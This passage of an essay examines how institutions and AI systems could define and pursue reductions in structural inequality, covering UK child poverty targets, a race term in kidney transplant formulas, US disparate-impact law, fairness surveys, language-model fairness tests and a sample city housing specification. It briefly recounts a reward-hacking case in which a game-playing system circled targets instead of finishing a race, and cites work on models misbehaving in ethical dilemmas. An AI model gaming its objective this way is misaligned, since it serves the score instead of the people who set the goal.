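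BASW's *Outcomes, Not Just Incomes* reports that child poverty fell from over 25 per cent in 1999 to 17.5 per cent by the early 2010s. It attributes the fall to large transfers through benefits and tax credits, along with pressure and support for parents to find work. It also calls the cost of reaching the 2020 target through further transfers prohibitive.

Nursery World's *Higher tax credits would cut poverty* gives the critics some support. It reports an estimate by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute, that an extra £3 a week per child would have been enough to meet the government's target for 2004–05. A small payment could therefore move many children across the poverty line. But the proposal would have cost £1 billion and benefited the poorest 3.5 million families with children, not just those close to the line. Parents who found work probably gained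 much more than a few pounds.

A proper test of the criticism would count how many of the families that crossed the poverty line ended up just above it, and track the incomes of the poorest over the same years. The headline figure measures neither. On the available evidence, "poverty plus a pound" is a better description of what the target rewarded than of how poverty fell.

In 2024, the IFS estimated that abolishing the household benefit cap, which limits the total benefits a family can receive, would lift only 10,000 children above the poverty line. Abolishing it would also make some of the poorest children significantly less poor. A minister judged only on the number of children below the line would have little reason to abolish the cap, and a machine optimizing for that number would give abolition little weight.

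The think tank Policy Exchange (2009) objected that the government's proposed targets concerned only the distribution of income, even though the government knew of other causes of damaged childhoods, such as joblessness, drug use and truancy. This objection is closer to a structural criticism, because transfers can hold the poverty rate down without changing what pushes families into poverty. But most of the causes Policy Exchange listed are features of families, and a structural account would add features of places, such as rents and the supply of jobs.

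Parliament abolished the targets in 2016. IFS's *Response to government's Child Poverty Strategy* (2025) notes that the government's latest plan, published in December 2025, aims for child poverty to fall but sets no numerical target. The IFS expects the plan's policies to reduce the number of children in relative poverty by about 550,000 by the end of the current parliament. The lack of a target means ministers cannot game one, but it also leaves voters without an agreed way to tell whether the plan has failed.

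### A race term in kidney medicine

American patients waiting for a kidney gain priority the longer they wait. For patients who are not yet on dialysis, the waiting period can start once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy people usually score 90 or more. Laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. According to SRTR (2024), a national register of transplant patients, the formulas historically gave black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same results. One common formula multiplied the estimate by about 1.16, so a black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored 20.9 and couldn't start accumulating waiting time.

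The formula discriminated by race as part of ordinary medical routine, so even a doctor with no prejudice would have delayed black patients by using it. It was also a written rule that someone could find and delete. OPTN, the national transplant network, banned such formulas in July 2022. In January 2023, it gave transplant programmes 365 days to review their waiting lists and correct the waiting times of black patients whom the old formulas had delayed. A programme had to document that a patient's score was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdated the patient's waiting time.

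HCPLive (2026) describes a study of 181,314 people on the waiting list, of whom 56,344 were black. Corrections credited 21,119 patients with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time each, or 51,061 years in total. This is a large gain, since the average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the change, black patients received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings than the earlier trend predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). According to Mass General Brigham, whose researchers took part in the study, the rate rose both for patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and for those who joined afterwards.

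The rate then levelled off, and ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports a more recent decline. A one-off correction would probably have a temporary effect, because it moves people up the list only once. It also does nothing for people whose doctors never put them on the list.

Missing records limited the repair too. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible black patients at one hospital received credit for extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Most of the rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Patients who had seen doctors least often before their kidneys failed were probably the least likely to have the records. Researchers at CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, found that 32 per cent of black patients' listings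 nationwide received a correction in the following year.

### What separated better targets from worse ones

A target needs to be close to its goal, but a high correlation between the two is not enough. In the health-care case, costs and illness were highly correlated, and programs trained on either did reasonably well at predicting both. The problem lay in the kind of error. In simplified form,

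cost = a × illness − d × B + e

B is 1 for a black patient and 0 for a white one, d is the shortfall in spending on black patients, and e is random error. Random error sends some help to the wrong people of both races. The shortfall takes help away from black patients only, and predicting cost more accurately does not remove it. A designer should therefore check whether a proxy's errors differ between groups before using it to reduce a gap. The kidney correction largely avoided this problem by directly restoring the waiting time patients had lost.

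Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by improving only one. The IFS argues that no single number can capture everything people care about in the distribution of living standards. Britain's Child Poverty Act 2010 contained four measures, including one for children who stay poor for years. A government that moved families a pound above the poverty line for one year could have improved the headline figure without improving the measure of persistent poverty. Using several measures still requires a decision about how much each one counts.

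Knowing the mechanism made repair much easier. The race term was a single multiplication, so a hospital with the right records could calculate the date each patient should have started waiting. Nobody could do the same for Sandy, because no single line in a formula raised her rent. The race term was also not the only cause of black kidney patients' disadvantages, which is one reason deleting it did not remove them.

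Independent audits can find what a designer misses, provided they don't rely on the same proxy. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used health-care programs, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how well they predicted cost. The program performed well by that standard. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the program's scores with patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and race. The program did not use race, but the hospital had recorded it. Without that record, the same bias would have been much harder to detect.

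Four cases are too few to prove that these features made the difference. The kidney case was also unusually easy, because one organisation had the authority both to ban the formula and to change the waiting list.

### What American law has allowed since 2025

An institution that finds a gap between groups also needs to know whether it may try to close the gap. American law has long recognised disparate impact, in which a practice that treats everyone alike on paper excludes more members of one group. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass an intelligence test. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because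 these requirements excluded more black workers and were not significantly related to doing the job well.

Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A worker has to identify a specific practice that causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact. The doctrine comes close to addressing structural inequality because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. But it applies to one practice at a time, so a similar rule for housing might have done little for Sandy, whose problem came from the entire market.

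In April 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only* (2026) describes what followed. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, told investigators to close all pending disparate-impact cases. In December, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Education Department did the same in July 2026. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar rule that the health department issued in 2026.

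Lenders no longer face a disparate-impact test under the main federal rule on equal access to credit. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 21 July 2026 and that fair-housing groups are challenging it in court. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced another lawsuit in October. In September, a federal court in Louisiana struck down disparate-impact rules of the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency nationwide, according to The Legal 500's *Louisiana District Court Vacates Nationwide Environmental Justice Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines.

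The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, and that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to improve their figures. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam and the city discarded the results. The argument is similar to Goodhart's law, since an employer under pressure to close a gap may adjust the numbers instead of removing a barrier. The Office would treat a disparate impact only as a possible sign of intentional discrimination, and would let employers keep any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose.

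The New Haven example also supports the other side, because the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the exam results was itself unlawful. The Office replies that employers still face pressure to discard such results. The executive order goes further and describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination in certain circumstances where outcomes differ. That is hard to reconcile with the three-step test, under which a gap alone does not establish discrimination and an employer can defend a useful exam.

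The National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers* reports that fourteen state attorneys general defended the disparate-impact doctrine in September 2026. They argue that a president cannot rewrite a statute Congress enacted, and they intend to keep enforcing disparate-impact law, including against hiring and lending algorithms. The statute remains in force, and workers can still sue under it. New Jersey has also written the doctrine into detailed state rules, which mortgage lenders are challenging, according to the same publication's *MBA Sues New Jersey Over Disparate Impact Rule*.

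The health-care program ignored race, and its maker had an ordinary business reason to predict costs. A regulator who looked only for intent to discriminate would probably have left it alone, while one who looked at effects would have had a reason to ask for a better label. Federal agencies still use figures on group outcomes, however. Hunton notes that they now use them against colleges as evidence of intentional discrimination.

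A Supreme Court case may determine how far institutions can go in reducing racial gaps by indirect means. Walsh (2026), in *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?*, explains that an Asian-American parents' group is suing the school district of Montgomery County, Maryland, over admissions to its selective programmes. The parents say the admissions criteria, which don't mention race, were designed to change the racial mix. In October 2026 the court agreed to decide whether such challengers must show that their racial group did worse overall, relative to its share of applicants, a question on which appeals courts have disagreed.

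The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a written instruction for a machine to narrow a racial gap could become evidence against the institution that wrote it. An instruction to improve schools in the poorest districts would probably be safer, even if it led the machine to the same plan.

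## Surveys of people and tests of language models

People can judge cases that no formula covers, so a designer might build a machine around judgement rather than a formula. The Democratic AI experiment did this with votes. A designer could also ask a language model, which has learned from much human writing about fairness. Either way, the judgements have to be consistent enough for a machine to follow, and someone has to decide whose judgements count.

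### Racism in laws and racism by individuals

Pollsters rarely ask about structural inequality by name. In one of the closest questions, Pew Research Center asked in October 2021 whether racism in the nation's laws or racism by individual people was the bigger problem for black people in the United States (*Black Americans differ from other U.S. adults*).

| Respondents | Racism by individuals | Racism in laws | No discrimination today |
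|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 23% | 10% |
| Black adults | 43% | 52% | 3% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 73% | 7% | 19% |

Majorities of white, Asian and Hispanic adults also chose individuals. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as those 65 and older to choose laws.

The 23 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people accept the idea of structural inequality, because neither answer describes it. In Sandy's case, no landlord discriminated and no law singled out a group. Someone who thought an ordinary housing market was maintaining a racial gap would have had to pick whichever answer seemed less wrong.

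Americans disagree even more about remedies. In another Pew survey from 2021, which The Washington Informer reported, 58 per cent of black adults said that most laws and major institutions needed to be completely rebuilt because they were fundamentally biased. Only 18 per cent of white adults agreed. In the October survey, 54 per cent of black adults wanted to rebuild the prison system completely, but only 34 per cent said the same of health care. Even a machine that followed only black Americans' judgement would therefore need different instructions for prisons and health care.

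Pew later asked whether it was a bigger problem that people overlook real racial discrimination or that they see it where it doesn't exist. Pew Research Center's *Americans are divided on whether society overlooks racial discrimination* (2023) reports that 53 per cent said overlooking it was the bigger problem and 45 per cent said the opposite, compared with 57 and 42 per cent in 2019. Answers differed sharply by party. According to Baptist Standard's *Who believes seeing ‘nonexistent’ racism is a big problem?*, 80 per cent of Democrats thought overlooking it was the bigger problem, while 74 per cent of Republicans thought the opposite. If a company hired people from both parties to label cases of discrimination, the average of their labels might represent a view that few of them held.

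Opinion also changes quickly. YouGov (2026) found in February that 41 per cent of Americans called racism a big problem, up from 32 per cent in January 2025. The figure was 69 per cent among Democrats and 16 per cent among Republicans. YouGov did not ask whether the problem lay in laws or in individuals, so its poll can't show whether structural explanations have become more common since 2021.

### When people accept an unequal result

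People agree more when they know why one person has more than another. In *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), more than 65,000 people in 60 countries decided how to share real money between strangers. According to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, two workers did a job online, and one received six dollars while the other received nothing. A third person could then leave the money alone or move some of it.

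The researchers told some of these third people that the winner had been lucky, and others that the winner had done better work. They told another group that the winner had been lucky but that moving money would waste some of it, so an equal split would cost two of the six dollars.

Across the world, people accepted much more inequality when it came from better work than when it came from luck. The money lost in redistribution, which Okun compared to a leak in a bucket, had far less effect on how much inequality they accepted. Most people therefore care more about why incomes differ, which Atkinson's index leaves out, than about this loss.

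Norwegians usually shared the money when the winner had won by luck, while people in China much more often let the winner keep everything. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release for the version published in September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. The view that performance should count but luck should not is most common in rich Western countries, so a model trained mainly on English text might well treat it as universal.

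Rich democracies also differ in how much inequality their people accept. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) reviews an earlier experiment in which Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians, whether it came from luck or performance. About the same share of people in each country accepted inequality from performance but not from luck. The gap arose because more Americans accepted both kinds and more Norwegians accepted neither.

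Outside an experiment, people have to judge for themselves what caused an inequality. *Fairness Across the World* found that people globally believe luck plays a greater role than merit in creating inequality. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found that people in many countries are sharply divided over whether the rich got rich through selfishness, and that those who believe they did tend to see inequality as unfair. Two people with the same principles could therefore judge the same city differently if they disagree about what caused its inequality.

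Structural inequality is also hard to classify as either luck or merit. One worker may perform better than another because she went to a better-funded school. In the experiment, her extra pay would count as a reward for performance, while Roemer would count at least part of it as an effect of circumstances. The results don't show how people would divide the money if they knew about the schools.

### What most Americans reject

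In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) used more realistic cases. They showed 1,602 American adults pairs of imaginary workers, described by sex, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings, and asked them to divide each pair's total earnings fairly. Some participants knew that one of the workers was real and that one participant's answer would set that worker's pay for a month, at between $500 and $5,700. They made nearly the same choices as the other participants, which suggests that hypothetical surveys can measure views about fairness reasonably well.

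Hufe and Weishaar called people egalitarian if they split the money almost equally in every pair, with at most one exception, and libertarian if they left it almost unchanged, again with at most one exception. About 1.5 per cent were egalitarian, 9.5 per cent were libertarian, and the other 89 per cent took intermediate positions. This last share depends on the method. A looser definition reduced it to 70 per cent, and the earlier experiment with American and Norwegian participants classified 15 per cent of Americans as egalitarian and 29 per cent as libertarian.

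"Intermediate" describes everyone left over, so it covers more than one view. One person might reward long hours and another a university degree. A designer could safely assume that most Americans reject both complete equality and complete acceptance of market outcomes, but would still have to choose from a large range in between.

People also don't always answer the same question the same way. Hufe and Weishaar repeated some questions after a week. The correlation between old and new answers was 0.61 across all repeated questions, but only 0.33 to 0.41 for any single question. A system trained on one quick judgement per case would therefore be trained partly on noise. Asking each person about several cases would help.

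### The figure on display

People usually need a statistic to judge a whole society, and the choice of statistic can change their judgement. Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026), in *The Metric is the Message?*, showed 1,246 Americans charts of incomes in six countries, two of them invented. Some participants saw only the chart, while others also saw one statistic, such as the Gini coefficient or the top 10 per cent's share of income. Participants rated how unequal and how fair each country was, then chose a tax rate that might apply to real workers.

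For the United States, people who saw the Gini coefficient chose an average tax of 42.7 per cent, while people who saw the top 10 per cent's share of the same incomes chose 48.7 per cent. For South Africa, a far more unequal country, people who saw the Gini chose 48.8 per cent. Changing the statistic therefore raised the chosen tax about as much as changing the country.

Across all six countries, the gap in chosen tax between the two statistics was 3.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between participants. Siniakova and colleagues calculate that the Gini itself would have to rise by 0.12 to 0.17 to change the chosen tax by as much, which is roughly the difference between the Netherlands and Argentina. The equivalent rise is large partly because people respond weakly to inequality. On the same calculation, going from perfect equality to one person owning everything would raise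 the chosen tax by only 20 to 28 points.

The Gini was not a neutral default, because people who saw it rated the countries as fairer and more equal than people who saw the chart alone did, although their taxes did not differ significantly. The other two statistics in the experiment, the share of the bottom 40 per cent and the ratio of the top share to the bottom share, had less consistent effects.

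Experts were less affected. Among 255 academics and policy staff, those who saw the Gini also thought the countries were more equal, but their fairness ratings and taxes did not differ significantly. The experts expected the effect on the public to be about three times its real size. Siniakova and colleagues also searched 39 newspapers and magazines in eight countries and found that those with left-leaning readers reported top shares more often and those with right-leaning readers the Gini.

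A city that asked residents to judge a housing plan would face the same problem. It could show them several statistics side by side, or test whether their answers change depending on which statistic they see. If the answers change, the residents' judgment partly reflects an official's choice of statistic.

### From a score to a written instruction

A written instruction replaces the score's formula with a sentence, and the model's training determines how it interprets whatever that sentence leaves open. A language model first learns to predict text, which exposes it to the many ways people use a word such as "fair". Its developer then trains it further on graded answers. The grades may come from people or from another model that compares each answer with written principles. This training still uses a score, but the score rates answers to questions rather than outcomes in a city.

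Companies publish some of these principles. The constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026 compares its model Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep political divides. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and avoid volunteering opinions on divisive issues. It should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have sections headed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Uphold fairness". Under these versions, models should apply the same standards to every group, with exceptions such as accommodations for disabled people.

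Neither document defines structural inequality. If a user asks why black families in a city own fewer homes, the model has to treat "structural racism" as an ordinary description of the evidence, one contested explanation among several, or a loaded term to avoid. An instruction to be neutral doesn't settle which of the three it is, because people disagree about that.

### When groups should receive different treatment

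Researchers study a model's view of fairness by asking it many questions and looking for patterns in the answers, because they can't read that view off a formula. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can identify when groups should be treated differently. Half of the questions call for different treatment and half for the same treatment. Some questions are factual, such as which groups an employer may legally prefer for a particular job. Others involve values, such as whether anyone should make a special effort to recruit black people to an occupation.

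Earlier tests mostly did not measure this ability. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 of them and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. Two of the ten models they studied, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored nearly perfectly on popular earlier tests but rarely above 75 per cent on the new ones.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognising differences. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but say that neither sex was overrepresented after the researchers asked it to be fair. Asking models to pay more attention to group differences made them treat groups differently where they should not have. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt could tell a model when different treatment is appropriate.

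Those models date from 2024. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the questions about values with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. The affirmative action questions ask whether an occupation should make extra efforts to recruit black Americans, white Americans or neither. The answer counted as correct is the underrepresented group, such as black Americans among university teachers, or neither if the groups are fairly balanced.

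The first figure in each cell below is how often the model recommended help for the right group when the answer key called for help. The second, calculated from the published accuracy scores, is how often it recommended help for one of the groups when the answer key called for none. A perfect model would score 100 and 0.

| How the researchers asked | GPT-5.6-Luna | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
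| Once, directly | 77% / 56% | 12% / 2% | 29% / 5% |
| A second time, average of three prompts | 25% / 9% | 7% / 1% | 27% / 2% |
| In two steps: does group membership matter here, and what is the answer? | 90% / 86% | 79% / 37% | 81% / 48% |
| After supplying the key's answer to the first step | 92% / 20% | 79% / 9% | 84% / 7% |

The three models gave very different advice when the researchers asked once. GPT-5.6-Luna usually recommended help, often even where the key marked it as unnecessary, while GLM-5.1 almost never recommended it. GPT-5.6-Luna's advice largely reversed when the researchers asked again. Two of the three follow-up prompts asked for an unbiased answer, and the other only repeated the question. The paper's tables seem to label these prompts inconsistently, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal came from the request to be unbiased.

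Zhang and colleagues argue that models recognise group differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They found some support for this inside seven smaller models, where patterns of activity linked to equal treatment were usually stronger by default. Their two-step method raised the first figure for every model, as they had hoped, but it also raised the second. GPT-5.6-Luna's overall accuracy fell from 60 to 52 per cent, close to what it would get by recommending help in every case, because in the first step it classified group membership as relevant in 97 per cent of questions. Its direct answers don't fit the theory well, since they already favoured different treatment.

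The last row is more encouraging, because once a model had the right principle, it gave the keyed answer in 85 to 89 per cent of cases. The main difficulty was therefore deciding when the principle applied. Two other sets of questions asked models to compare how harmful different stereotypes or jokes were. On these, supplying the wrong principle often made little difference, so a model's answer may not depend on the principle it is given.

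The tests have two limits. The models had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first, so they might do better in ordinary use. The answer key also contains a value judgement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest the questions about values, and they advise against averaging scores across different sets. Sowell's readers would reject the inference that underrepresentation justifies special recruitment. A model whose answers reflected their view would score badly on affirmative action even if it interpreted the question correctly.

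The questions also test only part of what understanding structural inequality would require. Answering them correctly requires identifying which group is underrepresented in an occupation, but not explaining how schools, housing or hiring produced the gap or predicting whether it would close by itself.

### Whether trained values carry over

A developer could train a model on thousands of good answers about hiring, but a city might then use it for bus routes or evictions, where the training may not carry over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied a similar problem in older Claude models, using general ethics instead of inequality. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero,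 although the two tasks were quite different. Training on documents explaining Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

If this result extends to inequality, a developer should supply correct answers about particular occupations and also explain why a gap matters and how institutions reproduce it. But Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, warns in a December update that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A city would therefore be wise to test a model on its own housing cases before relying on good results on hiring cases.

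### A government's definition of neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, and defines it to include the use of concepts such as systemic racism. It allows models to express ideological judgements that a user asks for or can readily see.

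The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. The rules require models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and let agencies end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its own AI contract clause in the autumn of 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The Pentagon followed in October with contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), which give a supplier 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

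Supporters of the order can point to evidence that models lean left. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), summarises a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent, but it never gave only right-leaning arguments. These results depend on who decides which arguments count as left-leaning, and they don't show whether the arguments are correct. They are still hard to reconcile with the balance both companies say they want.

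The same article reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, told the government that the draft contract rules relied on vague standards and that models, which produce answers by probability, cannot guarantee perfect accuracy. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, objects more fundamentally that the administration's neutrality is itself an ideology. In Smith's view, the administration assumes that properly designed technology is objective, and so treats any attempt to reduce unequal outcomes as political interference.

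Smith is right that the order favors one side. Whether institutions reproduce a racial gap is partly an empirical question, and a rule that treats the idea of systemic racism as dogma discourages one possible answer before anyone looks at the evidence. But a company that trained its model to assume structural causes for every gap would make the same mistake in the other direction.

The rival views of neutrality lead to the same judgment in some cases. If a model is asked to be fair and wrongly denies that women are overrepresented in an occupation as a result, it breaks the order's rule on truth and fails Wang and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues' paper opens with another example, the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini drew, which conservatives also condemned. Both sides could accept a requirement to report measured gaps accurately, but they would disagree when the model explained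 a gap or recommended closing it.

### Who may decide

Understanding structural inequality thoroughly and applying one definition with perfect consistency would not entitle a model to choose that definition for a city. Anthropic and OpenAI can decide what they sell, but no resident elected them. The federal government is elected and can decide what its agencies buy, but its purchasing rules do not bind a city council that wants different advice. Residents have the strongest claim to decide how their own city treats them, although a majority could vote against a minority's interests.

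In practice, the decision may fall to whoever chooses the software. An official who asked whether the city's colleges should try harder to recruit black lecturers would probably get a yes from GPT-5.6-Luna and a no from GLM-5.1. If the city had picked its supplier on price, it would have adopted a position on affirmative action without debating it.

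## What a specification of 'dismantling' would have to contain

A city that did not want its software supplier to settle such questions would have to write down its own answers. If it wanted to dismantle structural inequality, it would have to define the term, state what would count as success, and state what people or machines could do to achieve it.

### Reducing a gap and dismantling what causes it

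The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *Equality, Identity and Social Justice*, distinguishes affirmative remedies, which correct unequal outcomes but leave the arrangements that produce them in place, from transformative remedies, which change those arrangements. Either kind can satisfy an instruction to reduce a gap, but dismantling structural inequality requires a transformative remedy, so the gap has to stay closed after the intervention ends.

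In a hypothetical city, 60 per cent of adults whose parents owned a home own one themselves, compared with 40 per cent of adults whose parents rented. Left alone, this gap of 20 percentage points grows by 5 per cent a year. Suppose that grants to first-time buyers take 2 points off it each year. After five years the gap is 14.5 points, and the mayor can truthfully announce a reduction. The grants then end, and five years later the gap has grown to 18.5 points. If the city instead changes its housing rules so that the gap shrinks by 10 per cent a year without grants, it falls to 11.8 points after five years and 7 after ten. The new rules lower the multiplier m from 1.05 to 0.9, whereas the grants leave it unchanged.

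A couple who buy a home with a grant become homeowning parents, so a large enough grant programme might permanently improve the next generation's chances. Rule changes, meanwhile, can turn out to have little effect. A specification should therefore test whether the gap stays closed, rather than assume that rule changes will keep it closed and grants will not.

### Stopping rules, rankings and incomplete instructions

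In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber contrasted social problems with problems in chess and mathematics. A planner working on poverty cannot tell when the problem is solved the way a chess player can tell when the game is over, because poverty overlaps with other problems, such as schooling and health, and because people who blame different causes would recognise different solutions. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked".

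A social problem does not come with a stopping rule, but people can choose one. Many legislatures have set adulthood at 18, although people mature gradually. A city could similarly decide to count a gap below 5 points as closed, as long as it acknowledges that it chose the figure.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people can make progress on justice without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen compared this to art, where nobody needs to know what the perfect picture would look like to judge that a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh. Sen also accepted incomplete rankings, in which some pairs of options have no agreed order. In a 2008 lecture, *The Idea of Justice*, he said the economist Mahbub ul Haq fought injustice all his life without ever theorising about it. In the hypothetical city, residents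 with very different ideas of a just housing market could agree that fewer evictions at the same rents would be an improvement.

Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) objects that such comparisons depend on a theory of the ideal. One of its examples is a reform that would make society more just in the long run but require one generation to sacrifice for later ones. Judging this reform requires principles for weighing present losses against future gains. It is less clear that it requires a complete picture of a perfect society, since the comparison is still between two imperfect futures.

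Even with a good ranking, someone still has to specify it for a machine. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's objective to a contract. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every situation, but people can rarely write one. They cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of the facts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Objectives for machines have gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race.

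Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Language models have since learned many of these unstated terms from human writing, so this difficulty is smaller than it was in 2018. But a model can't learn a term from custom where custom supplies none, and people don't agree on how far a city should let house prices fall to help first-time buyers.

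Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, address this kind of disagreement through the ancient puzzle of how many grains someone can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. "Dismantled" is similarly vague. Some philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that nobody has discovered. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to engineers who try to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Other philosophers think no single scheme can capture everything people value, a view that goes with defending people's right to refuse a system altogether. A third view, which Dobbe and colleagues associate with technical standards for fair outcomes, is that a word's boundaries depend on what a community agrees.

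All of these responses have weaknesses when applied to housing. A renter's son who never applies for a mortgage may seem not to want a house when he expects to be turned down. Refusing every system leaves the present housing market as it is, and Dobbe and colleagues themselves ask whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society. And a standard that suits lenders may not suit tenants.

Dobbe and colleagues recommend that developers make such choices openly with the people affected, and treat dissent as a sign that the objective may be wrong. They take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for a choice between options that matter about equally but in such different ways that none is better than the others. If the city followed their advice, it would make its choice of 5 points openly. But they describe their framework as conceptual, and the city would still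 need a rule for settling disagreements that persist.

### A specification for home ownership

The hypothetical city might write the following specification. Its figures are illustrative, and another city could reasonably choose different ones.

| Clause | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Count everyone who lived in the city or its commuting suburbs at the age of ten, wherever they live now. |
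| Groups | Among those now aged 30 to 45, compare people whose parents rented at that time with people whose parents owned. |
| Causal claim | Large deposits and limits on building flats stop many renters' children from buying. |
| Outcomes | Home ownership, loss of a home through eviction or repossession, and housing costs as a share of income. |
| Floor | Neither group, and no district, may end up with less secure or less affordable housing than at the start. |
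| Permitted means | The system may recommend changes to building rules and allocate a fixed budget for grants. It may do nothing else. |
| Time horizon | Ten years, with published results every two years. |
| Persistence test | Grants to new applicants then end. Five years later, the ownership gap must be below 5 points and no wider than when they ended. |
| Revision | Only the elected council may change these clauses, on fixed dates and after public hearings. |

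The boundary clause stops the city from succeeding by pricing people out. Suppose the city has 1,000 renters' children, 400 of whom own homes. If the city counted only current residents and high rents drove out 200 of the 600 who did not own, the ownership rate would rise from 40 to 50 per cent. The gap would halve although nobody had bought a home. Counting people by where they lived at age ten keeps those 200 in the figures. Including the suburbs stops the city from moving its housing problem across the municipal border.

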